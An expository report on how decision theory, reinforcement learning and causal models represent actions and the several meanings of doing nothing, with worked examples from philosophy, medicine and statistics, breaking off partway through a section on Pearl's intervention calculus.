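# How decision models represent actions, including doing nothing

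## The parts of a decision model and five meanings of doing nothing

A decision model is a formal description of a choice. It lists what an agent can do, what lies outside the agent's control, and what follows from each combination of the two. The agent may be a person, a firm or a computer program. Philosophers and economists use such models to work out what a rational agent ought to choose, statisticians use them to estimate the effects of treatments, and engineers use them to train software that acts. Most of these models need an entry for not acting. That entry is harder to write than it looks, because "doing nothing" can mean several things with different consequences.

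### A single choice

The standard first example comes from the statistician Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). The philosopher Richard Jeffrey notes in *Savage's Omelet* that it is the book's only example. A cook finds five good eggs broken into a bowl and, beside it, an unbroken sixth egg that may be bad. The table below follows the version in Heckerman and Shachter's *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*.

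| | The egg is good | The egg is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | six-egg omelette | no omelette, five good eggs lost |
| Break it into a saucer first | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash |
| Throw it away | five-egg omelette, one good egg lost | five-egg omelette |

The rows are *options*, which are actions as the model describes them. Savage called them acts and defined them as functions from states to consequences. The columns are *states*, which describe the world apart from the agent's present choice. Each cell holds an *outcome*. The option and the state together determine the outcome, so all of the cook's uncertainty is about the egg.

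The table has no row labelled "do nothing". Savage stipulates that the egg goes to waste unless it goes into the omelette, so leaving it on the counter has the same outcomes as throwing it away. Without that stipulation, the table would need a fourth row for leaving the egg on the counter, because the egg would still be there for tomorrow's breakfast.

To rank the rows, the cook needs a probability for each state and a *utility* for each outcome, a number that measures how much the cook prefers it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the expected utility of an act $A$ as

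$$EU(A)=\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

The formula multiplies the utility of each outcome $o$ by its probability if the agent takes $A$, then adds up the products. Suppose a cook rates a six-egg omelette at 10, a five-egg omelette at 8 and no omelette at 0, and subtracts 1 for washing a saucer and 1 for throwing a good egg in the bin. If $p$ is the probability that the egg is good, the bowl has expected utility $10p$, the saucer $7+2p$ and the bin $8-p$. The saucer is best when $p$ is between 1/3 and 7/8. Above that range the cook should break the egg straight into the bowl, and below it the cook should throw the egg away unopened.

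The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker who gives rain a probability of 0.6 rates carrying an umbrella at 5, getting wet at 0, and staying dry with free hands at 10. Taking the umbrella then has an expected utility of 5, compared with 4 for leaving it at home. If the ratings change to 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella is now better, with an expected utility of 4.4 compared with 4. So a modeller who includes inaction has to decide how bad its outcomes are, not just how they rank against the others.

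Decision theorists disagree about how to define $P_A(o)$. In evidential decision theory, it is the probability of the outcome given that the agent does $A$, whereas in causal decision theory it reflects only what $A$ would cause. Both theories give the same probabilities for the omelette, since the cook's choice is no evidence about the egg.

### Choices over time

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) extends the model to a series of choices. It is the usual framework for reinforcement learning, in which a program uses rewards to learn how to act. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, defines an MDP as a tuple $\langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \rho_0, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{P}\rangle$, written here with $\mathcal{S}$ for the states.

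- $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of states and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions.
- $\rho_0$ gives the probability of each starting state.
- $\mathcal{R}(s,a)$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.
- $\mathcal{P}(s,a)(s')$ is the *transition function*: the probability that $s'$ comes next if the agent takes $a$ in $s$.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. A *policy* $\pi$ assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to what the agent has observed. Its value is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

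$$V^{\pi}_{\gamma}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathcal{R}(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, gives less weight to later rewards. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) explains it as an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps, at which a reward counts for about 37% of its undiscounted value. This horizon is 10 steps for $\gamma=0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma=0.99$.

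The discount factor alone can determine whether to act. Suppose a drug causes the patient 1 unit of discomfort today and brings 0.05 units of relief every day from tomorrow on, while going without it has a value of 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, the discounted relief adds up to 0.45, so the drug is not worth taking, but with $\gamma=0.99$ it adds up to 4.95, and the drug is worth taking. As Castro points out, a policy is optimal only relative to a discount factor.

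A second quantity, the action value $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the expected discounted reward from taking $a$ now and following $\pi$ afterwards. It lets us compare acting with not acting at a single step. The policy may still act at later steps, so the value of doing nothing now depends heavily on what the policy does later.

It also matters which part of the tuple inaction belongs to. Castro's running example is a suite of Atari video games that researchers use as a benchmark. The games are deterministic, so Mnih and colleagues in 2015 opened each episode with a random number of "no-ops", steps without a command, up to 30. Those steps vary the starting position and the learning program does not choose them, so they belong to $\rho_0$. A no-op that the program picks during a game is a member of $\mathcal{A}$, and the program can learn its value.

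Often the agent cannot see the state. A *partially observable* MDP (POMDP) adds a set of possible observations and a function that gives the probability of each one, given the state and the action. A policy that reacts only to the latest observation is generally no longer optimal. The agent has to keep a *belief*, meaning a probability for each state, or base its choice on part of its history. Inaction can then have a benefit that it lacks in a fully observed model, because the agent can learn about the state while it waits. For example, a doctor who waits a week before treating a fever learns how the fever develops.

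### Causes, and leaving them alone

A *causal graph* is a set of variables joined by arrows from direct causes to their effects. Following the arrows never leads back to a variable already visited. Each variable gets its value from its direct causes and from chance. The graph shows which other variables may change when someone forces a new value on one variable, an operation written $do(X=x)$.

Heckerman and Shachter, adapting Judea Pearl's framework, use the term "atomic intervention" for a decision attached to a variable. It has one setting for each value that someone could force on the variable, plus *idle*, which leaves the variable alone. If the variable is whether a patient takes a drug, the settings are "force yes", "force no" and "idle". In ordinary speech, both "force no" and "idle" could be called doing nothing about the drug, but nobody takes it under "force no", while some patients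 take it under "idle" for whatever reasons people usually have.

In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) have the agent decide whether to intervene at all, as well as where. The agent compares doing nothing with the interventions on equal terms.

### Five ways for a doctor to do nothing

In this report, *null action* means any formal representation of doing nothing. The example of a doctor and a drug has at least five distinct null actions.

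| Meaning | What it amounts to | A case in which it differs |
|---|---|---|
| No-op action | The doctor gives no order at this time step. | Yesterday's drip is still running, so the patient receives the drug anyway. |
| Leaving alone | Nobody intervenes on whether the patient takes the drug; the usual causes settle it. | The patient buys the drug at a pharmacy, which withholding would prevent. |
| Withholding | An intervention sets the dose to zero. | The doctor has to cancel a standing prescription, so a no-op would not achieve it. |
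| Refraining | The doctor could prescribe the drug and, by choice, does not. | The hospital has run out of the drug: the patient gets none, but the doctor has not refrained. |
| Agent absence | The doctor was never there. | A colleague would have covered the ward and prescribed the drug. |

Part of the confusion arises because the five meanings are about different things. A no-op and a refraining are about what the doctor does. Leaving alone and withholding are about a variable, the patient's intake of the drug. Agent absence is about whether there is a doctor to act at all.

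Heckerman and Shachter give a medical example that separates what the doctor does from whether the patient takes the treatment. The doctor recommends for or against the treatment, and the patient then takes it or not. Compliers follow the advice and defiers do the opposite, while always-takers and never-takers ignore it. Advising against the treatment therefore stops only compliers from taking it, and it causes defiers to take it.

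*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (Majeed, 2021) adds a no-op, a default "no-action" action, for moments when the agent is still "thinking" while its environment moves on. The decision problem stays formally the same, but the agent can now consider the effects of its own delay, which may be serious in a time-critical task.

### How the meaning changes the answer

The gap between leaving alone and withholding can be large. In *Prediction meets causal inference* (2020), van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues analysed records of 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, the artificial cleaning of the blood after kidney failure. Of these, 749 later received a kidney transplant. For a patient aged 50 on haemodialysis (the form that uses a machine), the ten-year risk of death came out as follows:

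- 59–62% if nobody receives a transplant, which is withholding;
- about 43% if hospitals go on allocating transplants as they did in those years, which is leaving alone;
- about 34% for dying *before* a transplant.

The 34% figure is also based on an unchanged allocation of transplants, but its outcome no longer includes deaths after a transplant. Anyone who took it for the risk of death without a transplant would underestimate that risk by at least 25 percentage points.

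These figures are only illustrative. The model predicts death from just age and type of dialysis, and van Geloven and colleagues warn against using it in the clinic. The withholding figure is the least reliable because it depends on assumptions that the data cannot test, chiefly that the analysts measured everything that influenced both who received a transplant and who died.

Still, a gap of this size is enough to reverse a decision. Suppose a therapy rules out a later transplant and carries a 50% risk of death within ten years. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the therapy has an expected utility of 0.50. Doing nothing has an expected utility of about 0.40 if it means withholding transplants and 0.57 if it means leaving their allocation unchanged. The therapy is therefore better than doing nothing in the first sense but worse than doing nothing in the second. The second comparison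 is the right one for a patient who could still get a kidney.

Researchers sometimes leave this unclear. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death on dialysis. For five of the models, the researchers stopped following patients at transplantation, which turns the prediction into the risk of death if a transplant is withheld. They did not explain this to readers in any of the five cases. For another five models, the researchers did not say how they handled transplants.

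Veit, Herrera and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term effects of asthma medication on asthma symptoms*, distinguished the two meanings. They followed 121 German children with asthma into early adulthood and estimated how common symptoms would be if all of them had taken control medication (the kind that prevents attacks) at two survey dates. They compared this with "no intervention", in which the children take whatever they actually took, and with a scenario in which nobody takes any. The relative risk of symptoms at the last follow-up was 1.28 compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.57) and 1.51 compared with nobody taking medication (1.19 to 1.83). Only the second result was statistically significant.

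The study does not establish that the medication causes asthma symptoms. The sample is small, Veit and colleagues had no data on how severe each child's asthma was, and sicker children may take more medication. The intervals also overlap a good deal, so the study does not establish that the two comparisons differ. But a reader who saw only the phrase "compared with doing nothing" could not tell which of the two results it referred to.

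How we judge a person's choice also depends on what we compare it with. Suppose a doctor decides not to prescribe a drug and the patient gets worse. The patient is worse off than if the doctor had prescribed it. If we instead compare the choice with the doctor's absence, the answer depends on who else would have been there. The patient would have done better without this doctor if a colleague would have prescribed the drug, but the doctor made no difference if no one else would have been on the ward.

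### The order of work

Someone who builds a decision model, or checks one, can take the steps in this order:

1. List the options. For each null action, write down which meaning it has and how long it lasts.
2. Give every option a mathematical form, such as a row in a table, a member of $\mathcal{A}$, a setting of a variable or a whole policy.
3. Separate the probabilities that describe what happens when people merely watch from those that describe an intervention, and settle whether the agent may treat its own choice as evidence.
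4. Write transitions and rewards for the null action as carefully as for the others. A disease progresses during a no-op.
5. Calculate the values and compare them.
6. Choose the *baseline*, the state, action or course of events against which to measure side effects or harm. It need not be a null action that the agent could actually choose.
7. Test whether an agent that runs on the model can choose to do nothing, and whether it does so when that is the best option.

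## Deciding which options to list and what kind of object each one is

Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, notes that a roulette player's options are the bets that the game allows. A hiker at a flooded stream or a doctor on a ward has no rules that supply the options, so someone has to list them. Expected utility ranks only the options on the list, so the highest-ranked option may be one that should not have been listed, or may be worse than one that was left out.

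Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, thinks it is almost right to say that an agent's options are the things she can do, but "can" needs a definition. Someone who falls out of a helicopter will reach the ground whatever they want, whereas a walker at a junction goes left or right depending on what they believe and want. Schwarz therefore says that an agent can do something if some decision available to her would bring it about. A decision is available if she would make it, given suitably different beliefs and desires. The definition requires a decision because a different state of mind could also include the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and nobody can acquire that belief by deciding to.

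### A berry of uncertain kind

A walker considers eating a berry from a shrub. It is a blueberry, but for all she knows it could be a poisonous tutsan berry. If she eats it, she eats a berry, eats a blueberry, and eats a berry on a Sunday afternoon. Schwarz treats these as three descriptions of one act. The calculation depends on which description goes into the row of the decision table.

Suppose that eating a blueberry is worth 1, poisoning is worth −20 and walking past is worth 0, and that she gives tutsan a probability of 0.3. "Eat a berry from this shrub" then scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−20) = −5.3, so she should walk past. "Eat a blueberry" scores 1, but only because its description assumes that the berry is safe. Evidential and causal decision theory both go wrong here. They differ in how they suppose that she eats a blueberry, but the chance of poisoning is about zero either way.

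Schwarz proposes three conditions on a list of options, which he presents as intuitive and does not claim to prove:

- *Ability*: a proposition is an option only if the agent can make it true.
- *Cover*: for anything the agent can make true, the list has an option that would lead to it if she chose that option.
- *Maximality*: a proposition is an option only if no other option entails it.

Without Ability, the best option for the walker at the junction might be to fly. Cover rules out a list that includes turning left but omits turning right. Maximality removes "raise a hand" from a list that already has "raise the left hand" and "raise the right hand".

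Besides removing duplicates, Maximality can remove a vague option whose expected utility is misleading. In another of Schwarz's cases, a person gets a reward if her eyes close unintentionally and a punishment if she closes them on purpose. She can't make them close unintentionally, so she sensibly plans to keep them open. Given that plan, if her eyes did close, it would probably be by accident. "Close my eyes" therefore has a high expected utility, although anyone who chose it would get the punishment. Maximality removes this option once the more specific "close my eyes on purpose" is on the list.

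The three conditions still allow "eat a blueberry", since the walker can in fact make it true. The options listed must also depend on what she knows. A good test is whether she could become certain of the proposition just by making a decision. This is stricter than another proposal, which requires only that she be certain she can make the proposition true. In a variant with two berries, she knows that one is a blueberry and the other a tutsan berry, but not which is which. She can be certain that some decision of hers would lead to eating the blueberry, so that option passes the weaker test. But she could not become certain that she was eating the blueberry just by making a decision, so it fails the stricter test and its row should be removed. "Eat the berry on the left" comes much closer to passing.

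### Why "not taking the train" is a bad option

A modeller who has written down one option is tempted to complete the list with its negation. Take a commuter for whom the train is worth 6, driving 8 and walking 2. If the list is "take the train" and "don't take the train", the second row covers both driving and walking. Suppose she thinks that, if she does not take the train, she will drive with probability 0.25 and walk with probability 0.75. The row then scores

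$$0.25\times 8+0.75\times 2=3.5$$

and the train wins with 6. But the best thing she could do is drive.

The arithmetic is correct and the list is wrong. It violates Cover, because no option on it would lead to driving if she chose it: by her own estimate, choosing "don't take the train" would probably lead to a walk. Whether the row beats the train depends on a prediction about what she will do herself, and it does so only if the probability of driving is above 2/3. She is treating as a forecast something that she could simply decide. (Whether agents can assign probabilities to their own acts at all is a matter of dispute.)

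Even if driving and walking are added as separate rows, it is safer to leave the negation out. Keeping it would do no harm in evidential decision theory, because its score is an average of the scores for driving and walking, and an average cannot exceed its highest component. But Schwarz reports an argument by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel that the negation's score is not guaranteed to stay within that limit in causal decision theory.

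"Do nothing" usually means only that one particular action isn't taken. A row labelled "don't prescribe the drug" covers sending the patient home, keeping her under observation, prescribing something else and calling a specialist. These may differ from one another more than any of them differs from prescribing. The row's score is then an average over what the doctor tends to do instead, and if the doctor tends to choose badly, the drug can look better than it is. The remedy is to write down what the doctor does instead, such as "give no drug, keep the patient on the ward and take her temperature again at six".

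A no-op action is specific enough as long as the model defines what sending no command means and how long it lasts. Withholding a drug is only partly specific, because "set the dose to zero" specifies the dose but not what else the doctor might do during that hour.

### Acts, decisions or commands

Even a specific description of an option can imply success when the agent doubts she will succeed. In Hedden's main example, a hiker, Jane, comes to a creek where fast water reaches mid-thigh. She is able to ford it, and doing so would be best because it saves a detour, but she seriously doubts that she can. "Ford the creek" entails getting across, so the expected utility of that row leaves out the possibility that the current sweeps her away, which is the same defect that "eat a blueberry" has.

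Hedden draws three requirements from cases like this. An agent must be able to do whatever counts as an option, she must believe that she can do it, and any two agents with the same beliefs and desires must have the same options. He argues for the last requirement by pointing out that Jane might have a twin with an identical state of mind who is unable to ford the creek. If their options differed, they might have to do different things, and neither could know which. Fording the creek cannot meet all three requirements, so Hedden concludes that an agent's options are the decisions she is able to make now. Jane's list then includes "decide to ford the creek", and the possible outcomes in that row include a failed attempt.

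Another of his cases, about inaction, supports the view more directly. A churchgoer would like to stay at home tomorrow. She believes that God punishes people who decide to skip church but not people who forget or sleep through the alarm. Suppose church is worth 0, a morning at home 5 and the punishment −100, and she thinks that if she ends up at home, there is a 2% chance that she will have decided to. "Stay at home" then scores 5 − 2 = 3 and beats church, while "decide to stay at home" scores −95. She needs the second figure because she cannot choose to oversleep. Only refraining is punished, but the row "stay at home" also covers mornings when she oversleeps.

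Mullen (2018), in *Options for Decision Theory*, also holds that options are typically decisions that the agent is certain she can make. He separates decisions from outer actions, such as pulling a lever, and from *tryings*, which lie between the two. Suppose Mary secretly straps down Benny's right arm and then tells him to raise it. Benny decides to raise it and tries, since his nerves fire and his muscles contract, but the arm does not move.

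Options could also be tryings. In *Trying without fail*, Holguín and Lederman (2024) argue that anyone who tries to try to do something does try to do it. If they are right, trying to try cannot fail the way trying to ford a creek can. Some agents are unsure even about which decisions they can make. For them, Mullen drops the idea that an option resembles an action and treats it instead as a counterfactual, a claim about what would happen if something else were the case.

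Schwarz objects that decisions need a description just as much as acts do. He borrows Jeffrey's example of an experienced marksman who adjusts his aim to the wind and the quality of his rifle, in effect choosing among thousands of settings of his joints. "Decide to hit the target" does not distinguish between these settings, so a list with only that row violates Cover. "Decide to set my joints in exactly this way" does, but the marksman has no idea which setting he is choosing. Suppose someone offered him a prize for deciding on one particular setting. If that decision, under that description, were one of his options, he would be irrational not to collect the prize, yet nobody would call him irrational for failing to do so.

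Koon (2020), in *Options Must Be External*, argues against Hedden's requirement that people in the same state of mind have the same options. In Koon's example, a man can invest his savings, buy lottery tickets or jump into a woodchipper. Unknown to him, a guardian angel would redirect his brain if he were about to decide on the woodchipper. Deciding on the woodchipper is therefore not an option for him, although it would be for a man in the same state of mind who had no angel.

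Hedden originally replied to these cases that the demands of rationality do not apply to someone whom such a being is monitoring. Koon finds this implausible, because when the man buys lottery tickets and the angel never steps in, he still ought to have invested. Koon reports that Hedden later narrowed the exemption to people who cannot choose what looks best to them, and answers that someone who cannot invest still ought to prefer the lottery tickets to the woodchipper.

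He then generalises the argument. For any agent at any moment, there could be someone in exactly the same state of mind who dies in the next instant. This duplicate has no options, because carrying out an option takes time, even when the option is only a decision. So if agents in the same state of mind always had the same options, no agent would ever have any.

This is a strong case against Hedden's third requirement. It removes his main reason for insisting on decisions but does not rule them out, and the church example still counts in their favour.

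Koon himself proposes listing combinations of the smallest movements that the agent consciously controls. Each option specifies, for a short interval, a setting for every muscle and mental faculty under conscious control, so "ford the creek" is much too coarse to qualify. Doing nothing has no special place on the list, because keeping still is also a combination of settings for every one of these muscles. Koon concedes that the list would be too long for anyone to write out, but he thinks the same is true of a full list of decisions.

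A smaller version of the blueberry problem also arises with the option "raise my arm". Schwarz points out that a person who raises her arm cannot be paralysed. The option is therefore rated higher because it rules out paralysis, even though that is no reason to raise an arm.

Schwarz's solution begins with a robot whose decision module can send a command, $L$. The command normally makes the robot move left, but a wall may block it or the floor may be slippery. "Move left" is not an option, since the robot may fail. Jeffrey once suggested that an option is a kind of gamble, such as moving left with probability 0.8 and staying put with probability 0.2. But these probabilities should change when the robot learns that the floor is wet, and the robot needs a way to calculate the new ones.

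For each command $L$, Schwarz therefore adds a new element $L^*$ to the things the robot assigns probabilities to. $L^*$ is a bare tag that describes no movement or electrical signal and is logically independent of every ordinary statement about the world. The robot can still learn how likely it is to move left given $L^*$ on a dry floor or a wet one. When it chooses $L$, it becomes certain of $L^*$, and this certainty does not rule out walls, paralysis or poison. Schwarz calls these tags "virtual" option propositions and suggests modelling people in the same way.

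The tags satisfy Cover because there is one for every decision the agent can make, and they satisfy Maximality because no tag entails another. In Schwarz's account, decisions initiate "action or inaction", so doing nothing gets its own tag, and the agent has to learn its consequences as it does for any other tag. For example, a robot on a slope may find that it rolls when it sends no command.

This solution requires Schwarz to set aside cases in which something prevents the agent from making a decision, because those cases violate Ability. He also admits that it has difficulty with an agent who merely suspects that a demon would strike her down before she could complete the decision to turn left. Intuitively, she has a reason not to make that decision, but in a world where she does make it, no demon has stopped her.

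For practical work, Schwarz recommends ordinary descriptions such as "eat a berry from the shrub", which usually give the right answer. If failure is a serious possibility, or if it matters whether the agent acted on purpose, the modeller can put "decide to" or "try to" in front of the description. For a program, the commands it can send already provide the list of options.

### A later failure to act

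Some options take time, and the agent may not finish them. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter 1986) describes the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Hedden retells. An editor invites the professor to write an article. It would be best to accept and write it, second best to decline, and worst to accept and not write it, because the editor would be annoyed and the professor would lose future invitations. He is able to write the article, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and never write it.

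Accepting and writing is worth 10 in this example, accepting and not writing is worth −5, and declining is worth 4. *Actualists* evaluate an option by what the agent would do if he took it. The professor would not write if he accepted, so accepting is worth −5 and he ought to decline. *Possibilists* say he ought to accept, because the best course open to him over the whole period begins with accepting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the dispute as being about whether facts about how an agent would freely act help determine what he is obliged to do.

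Both views have awkward consequences. A possibilist tells the professor to accept, knowing that this will lead to the worst result. An actualist seems to excuse him because of his own weakness. Actualism also appears to contradict itself, because it implies that he ought to decline if the options are "accept" and "decline", but that he ought to accept and write if accepting is split into "accept and write" and "accept and don't write".

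*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's reply that the professor ought to decline only because he would not write if he accepted. If he did accept and write, he would have no obligation to decline, so he can do everything he ought to do. In a passage that appears in *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009), they also separate evaluating options from selecting which ones to list, and write that the right list depends on which question one wants to answer.

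Hedden thinks this reply works for what the professor ought to do given the facts, but not for what he ought to do given his beliefs. By writing the article, the professor could change the fact that he would not write it, but he cannot change what he believes at the moment of choice. On Hedden's account, the professor should consider only the decisions he can make now, and because he believes that deciding to accept will end badly, he ought to decide to decline.

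This does not fully excuse him, because one can still criticise him for lacking self-control or for believing in his own weakness without good evidence. He escapes criticism altogether only if his evidence was good but misleading and if he was not to blame for it.

In a decision model, the disagreement is about whether the later inaction belongs in the state or in the option. If "he will write" is part of the state, it is a forecast with probability $w$. Accepting is then worth $10w-5(1-w)=15w-5$, which beats declining when $w$ is above 0.6. If writing is part of the option, it is a choice, and the best row is "accept and write".

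An MDP allows both calculations. The action value $Q^{\pi}$ of accepting is −5 if the policy $\pi$ describes the professor's real habits, and 10 if $\pi$ is the best available policy. The professor should act on the −5 unless a decision made today settles what happens later.

Sometimes the agent can take a step now that ensures a later action, and that step then belongs on the list of options. The professor could accept and arrange for a colleague to collect a page of the article every Friday.

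Doing nothing *for now* has the same structure. "Wait a week, then treat if the fever persists" has its calculated value only if someone reassesses the patient after a week. A doctor who knows that patients get lost between shifts should include that risk when evaluating the option to wait.

### Three forms for an action

Once the list is settled, each option needs a mathematical form. Savage represents an option as a function from states to outcomes, such as a row of the omelette table. Because the function has an entry for each state, it includes risks that a description like "eat a blueberry" leaves out. Writing options this way also shows when a negation is too vague to list. The row for "don't take the train" can't be filled in, because the outcome on a dry day depends on whether the commuter drives or walks.

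The form has two limitations. First, Savage counts every function from states to outcomes as an act, and Mullen notes that some of these functions are not options in any ordinary sense. The omelette table has two states and six different outcomes, which makes 36 functions, and the cook can carry out three of them. Second, two actions that match in outcome in every state become a single act. In Savage's version of the story, this happens with throwing the egg away and leaving it on the counter.

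The third limitation is that the agent's choice must not affect which state is the actual one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives an example of the error that results when it does. A student reasons that she will either pass an exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort in both cases, so she should not study. She wrongly treats "pass" and "fail" as states, although studying makes passing more likely. This mistake favours inaction whenever acting has a drawback, because doing nothing avoids that drawback in every state.

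Savage's form can handle the exam if we change its columns to states that the student's choice does not affect, such as "she passes only if she studies" and "she passes whether or not she studies." The philosopher David Lewis called such a state a *dependency hypothesis*, a maximally specific proposition about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on her present acts.

Jeffrey's form treats an option as a proposition that the agent makes true. States and outcomes are also propositions, and the agent weights the utility of each outcome by her *credence*, or degree of belief, in that outcome given the option. The exam example no longer needs special columns, because the student's credence in passing is higher given that she studies. Treating one's own act as evidence creates difficulties, however, such as Newcomb's problem. The modeller can also describe an option in as much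 detail as the problem needs.

Jeffrey's form has the drawback of giving a score to any proposition with a positive credence. Hedden's example is the proposition that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago, which has a very high expected utility but isn't something anyone can do now. "Don't take the train" also gets a score. Anyone using Jeffrey's form therefore needs conditions like Ability, Cover and Maximality to keep such propositions off the list of options.

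The third approach is to leave actions undefined. Heckerman and Shachter take an act as a primitive, as many decision analysts do, and require only that the act and the state together determine the consequence. Dawid (2021), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, manages without such states. Each action $a$ picks out a probability distribution $P_a$, which describes the agent's uncertainty about what would happen if she took $a$. If $L(y,a)$ is the loss from taking $a$ when the outcome is $y$, she should choose the action with the smallest expected loss:

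$$\bar L(a)=\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim P_a}\left[L(Y,a)\right]$$

The action itself is a decision variable and has no probability distribution.

Dawid's example is someone with a headache who is deciding whether to take two aspirins. Let $Z$ be the time until the headache goes away and $Y=\log Z$. For simplicity, Dawid gives $Y$ a normal distribution with mean $\mu_1$ if she takes the aspirins and $\mu_0$ if she does not, with the same variance in both cases. If she cares only about how long the headache lasts, she should take the aspirins when $\mu_1$ is smaller than $\mu_0$.

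The action labelled 0 needs a distribution, just as the action labelled 1 does. The zero is only a label, and $P_0$ describes how headaches go away without aspirin. Dawid contrasts this with choosing whether to carry an umbrella. Those two actions can have the same distribution, because neither affects the rain, and differ only in the loss.

A primitive action avoids the berry problem, provided that $P_a$ includes the ways an attempt can fail. It also keeps two actions distinct even if they have the same consequences. But the modeller can't tell from the symbol $a$ whether it stands for something specific or for a careless negation, or from the mathematics whether one action on the list includes another. The modeller therefore has to check the list in words before turning it into symbols.

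### Counting states

Heckerman and Shachter's states can express something that Dawid's distributions leave out. Their example is a smoker who can continue or quit and who either gets cancer or does not. They distinguish four states:

| State | If the smoker continues | If the smoker quits | Effect of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cancer | no cancer | prevents the disease |
| 2 | no cancer | no cancer | none, she stays healthy anyway |
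| 3 | cancer | cancer | none, she falls ill anyway |
| 4 | no cancer | cancer | brings the disease on |

Nobody can observe which state is actual. For example, a smoker who quits never finds out for certain what would have happened if she had continued.

The table has four rows because a state only has to specify the consequence of each act. If each of $a$ acts can have any of $c$ consequences, there are at most $c^a$ states. Here there are two acts and two consequences, which gives $2^2=4$. If the smoker could also cut down, there would be three acts and up to $2^3=8$ states.

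In Heckerman and Shachter's example of the doctor's recommendation, there are four consequences, each specifying whether the patient takes the treatment and whether she recovers. A state specifies the consequence of each act, so two acts give $4^2=16$ states. They rule out the four in which the recommendation affects whether the patient recovers but not whether she takes the treatment. If the doctor can also say nothing, the upper limit on the number of states rises to $4^3=64$.

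Many problems need far fewer states than the limit. The omelette table has three acts and six consequences, which would allow 216 states, but it needs only two because the consequence of each act depends only on whether a single egg is good or rotten.

The extra detail is not always useful. Suppose that a smoker has a 20% risk of cancer if she continues and a 5% risk if she quits. Dawid's method requires only those two numbers to choose between the options. They do not determine the probabilities of the four states. State 3, in which she gets cancer either way, could have any probability from 0 to 5%, so state 1, in which quitting saves her, could have any probability from 15% to 20%. Someone who wants to know how likely it is that continuing would harm her in particular needs the probability of state 1, but data on how many people get cancer under each choice cannot determine it.

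### The act with the same outcome in every state

Savage's framework includes *constant acts*, functions that give the same outcome in every state. Savage uses them to define preferences between outcomes. Preferring one outcome to another means preferring the act that always yields the first to the act that always yields the second. Because its outcome is the same in every state, a constant act can seem to represent doing nothing.

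In the smoking example, doing nothing is not a constant function, meaning one that gives the same consequence in every state. The smoking table allows $2^4=16$ functions from states to consequences, including the constant function "no cancer in all four states". The smoker doesn't have that option, because in state 3 she gets cancer whatever she does. Her two real options are continuing and quitting, and the consequences of both vary with the state. Either could be called inaction, since continuing leaves her habits as they are and quitting means no longer lighting cigarettes.

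Getting the same outcome in every state may take work. A cook who wants a six-egg omelette whether or not the sixth egg is good has to buy a spare. By contrast, someone who simply leaves an umbrella at home gets wet if it rains and stays dry if it doesn't.

People probably confuse doing nothing with a constant act because of how bets are modelled. A person who declines a bet on a horse race has the same amount of money whichever horse wins, so declining is a constant act if nothing else in the model depends on the race. If she already has money on one of the horses, her outcome after declining a second bet still varies with the winner. When the row for doing nothing has the same entry in every column, the modeller should check whether the outcome is really the same in every state or whether someone has just copied the present situation across the row.

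## Separating what is observed from what is done

Each option needs probabilities as well as a mathematical form, and these often come from records of what people did in the past. Suppose a hospital manager has to decide what to do about a treatment that the doctors currently prescribe as they see fit. In this invented example, half of the patients are severe cases and half are mild. The doctors treat 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. Treatment raises a severe patient's chance of recovery from 0.3 to 0.5 but lowers a mild patient's from 0.8 to 0.6. For every 1,000 patients, the records look like this:

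| | Treated | of whom recovered | Untreated | of whom recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 200 | 100 | 30 |
| Mild | 100 | 60 | 400 | 320 |
| All | 500 | 260 | 500 | 350 |

Recovery is 52% among treated patients and 70% among untreated ones, so a manager who saw only the bottom row might ban the treatment. Those percentages come from *conditioning*, which means updating probabilities after learning a variable's value. If we learn that a patient received the treatment, 52% is the right probability that she recovers. But it is low mainly because a treated patient is probably a severe case, and banning the treatment would not make anyone's illness milder.

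### Dropping the doctors' factor

In *A Probabilistic Calculus of Actions*, a 1994 conference paper, Pearl (2013) illustrates the difference with a barometer. One person reports observing a certain reading, and another reports setting the barometer to that reading by hand. Conditioning on the reading has the same effect in both cases, but only the observation is evidence about an incoming storm.

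His remedy starts from the causal graph. The probability of any complete course of events is a product with one factor per variable, namely the probability of its value given its direct causes. With $s$ for severity, $t$ for treatment and $r$ for recovery, the clinic has three factors:

$$P(s,t,r)=P(s)\,P(t\mid s)\,P(r\mid s,t)$$

The middle factor describes the doctors' habits. If the manager sets the treatment, those habits no longer matter, so we drop the factor and keep the other two:

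$$P(s,r\mid do(T=t))=P(s)\,P(r\mid s,t)$$

Treating everyone then gives a recovery rate of 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. Treating no one gives the same rate, 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, because the benefit to severe patients cancels the harm to mild ones.

In general, Pearl divides the original probability by the factor of the variable that someone sets, and gives probability zero to every other value of that variable:

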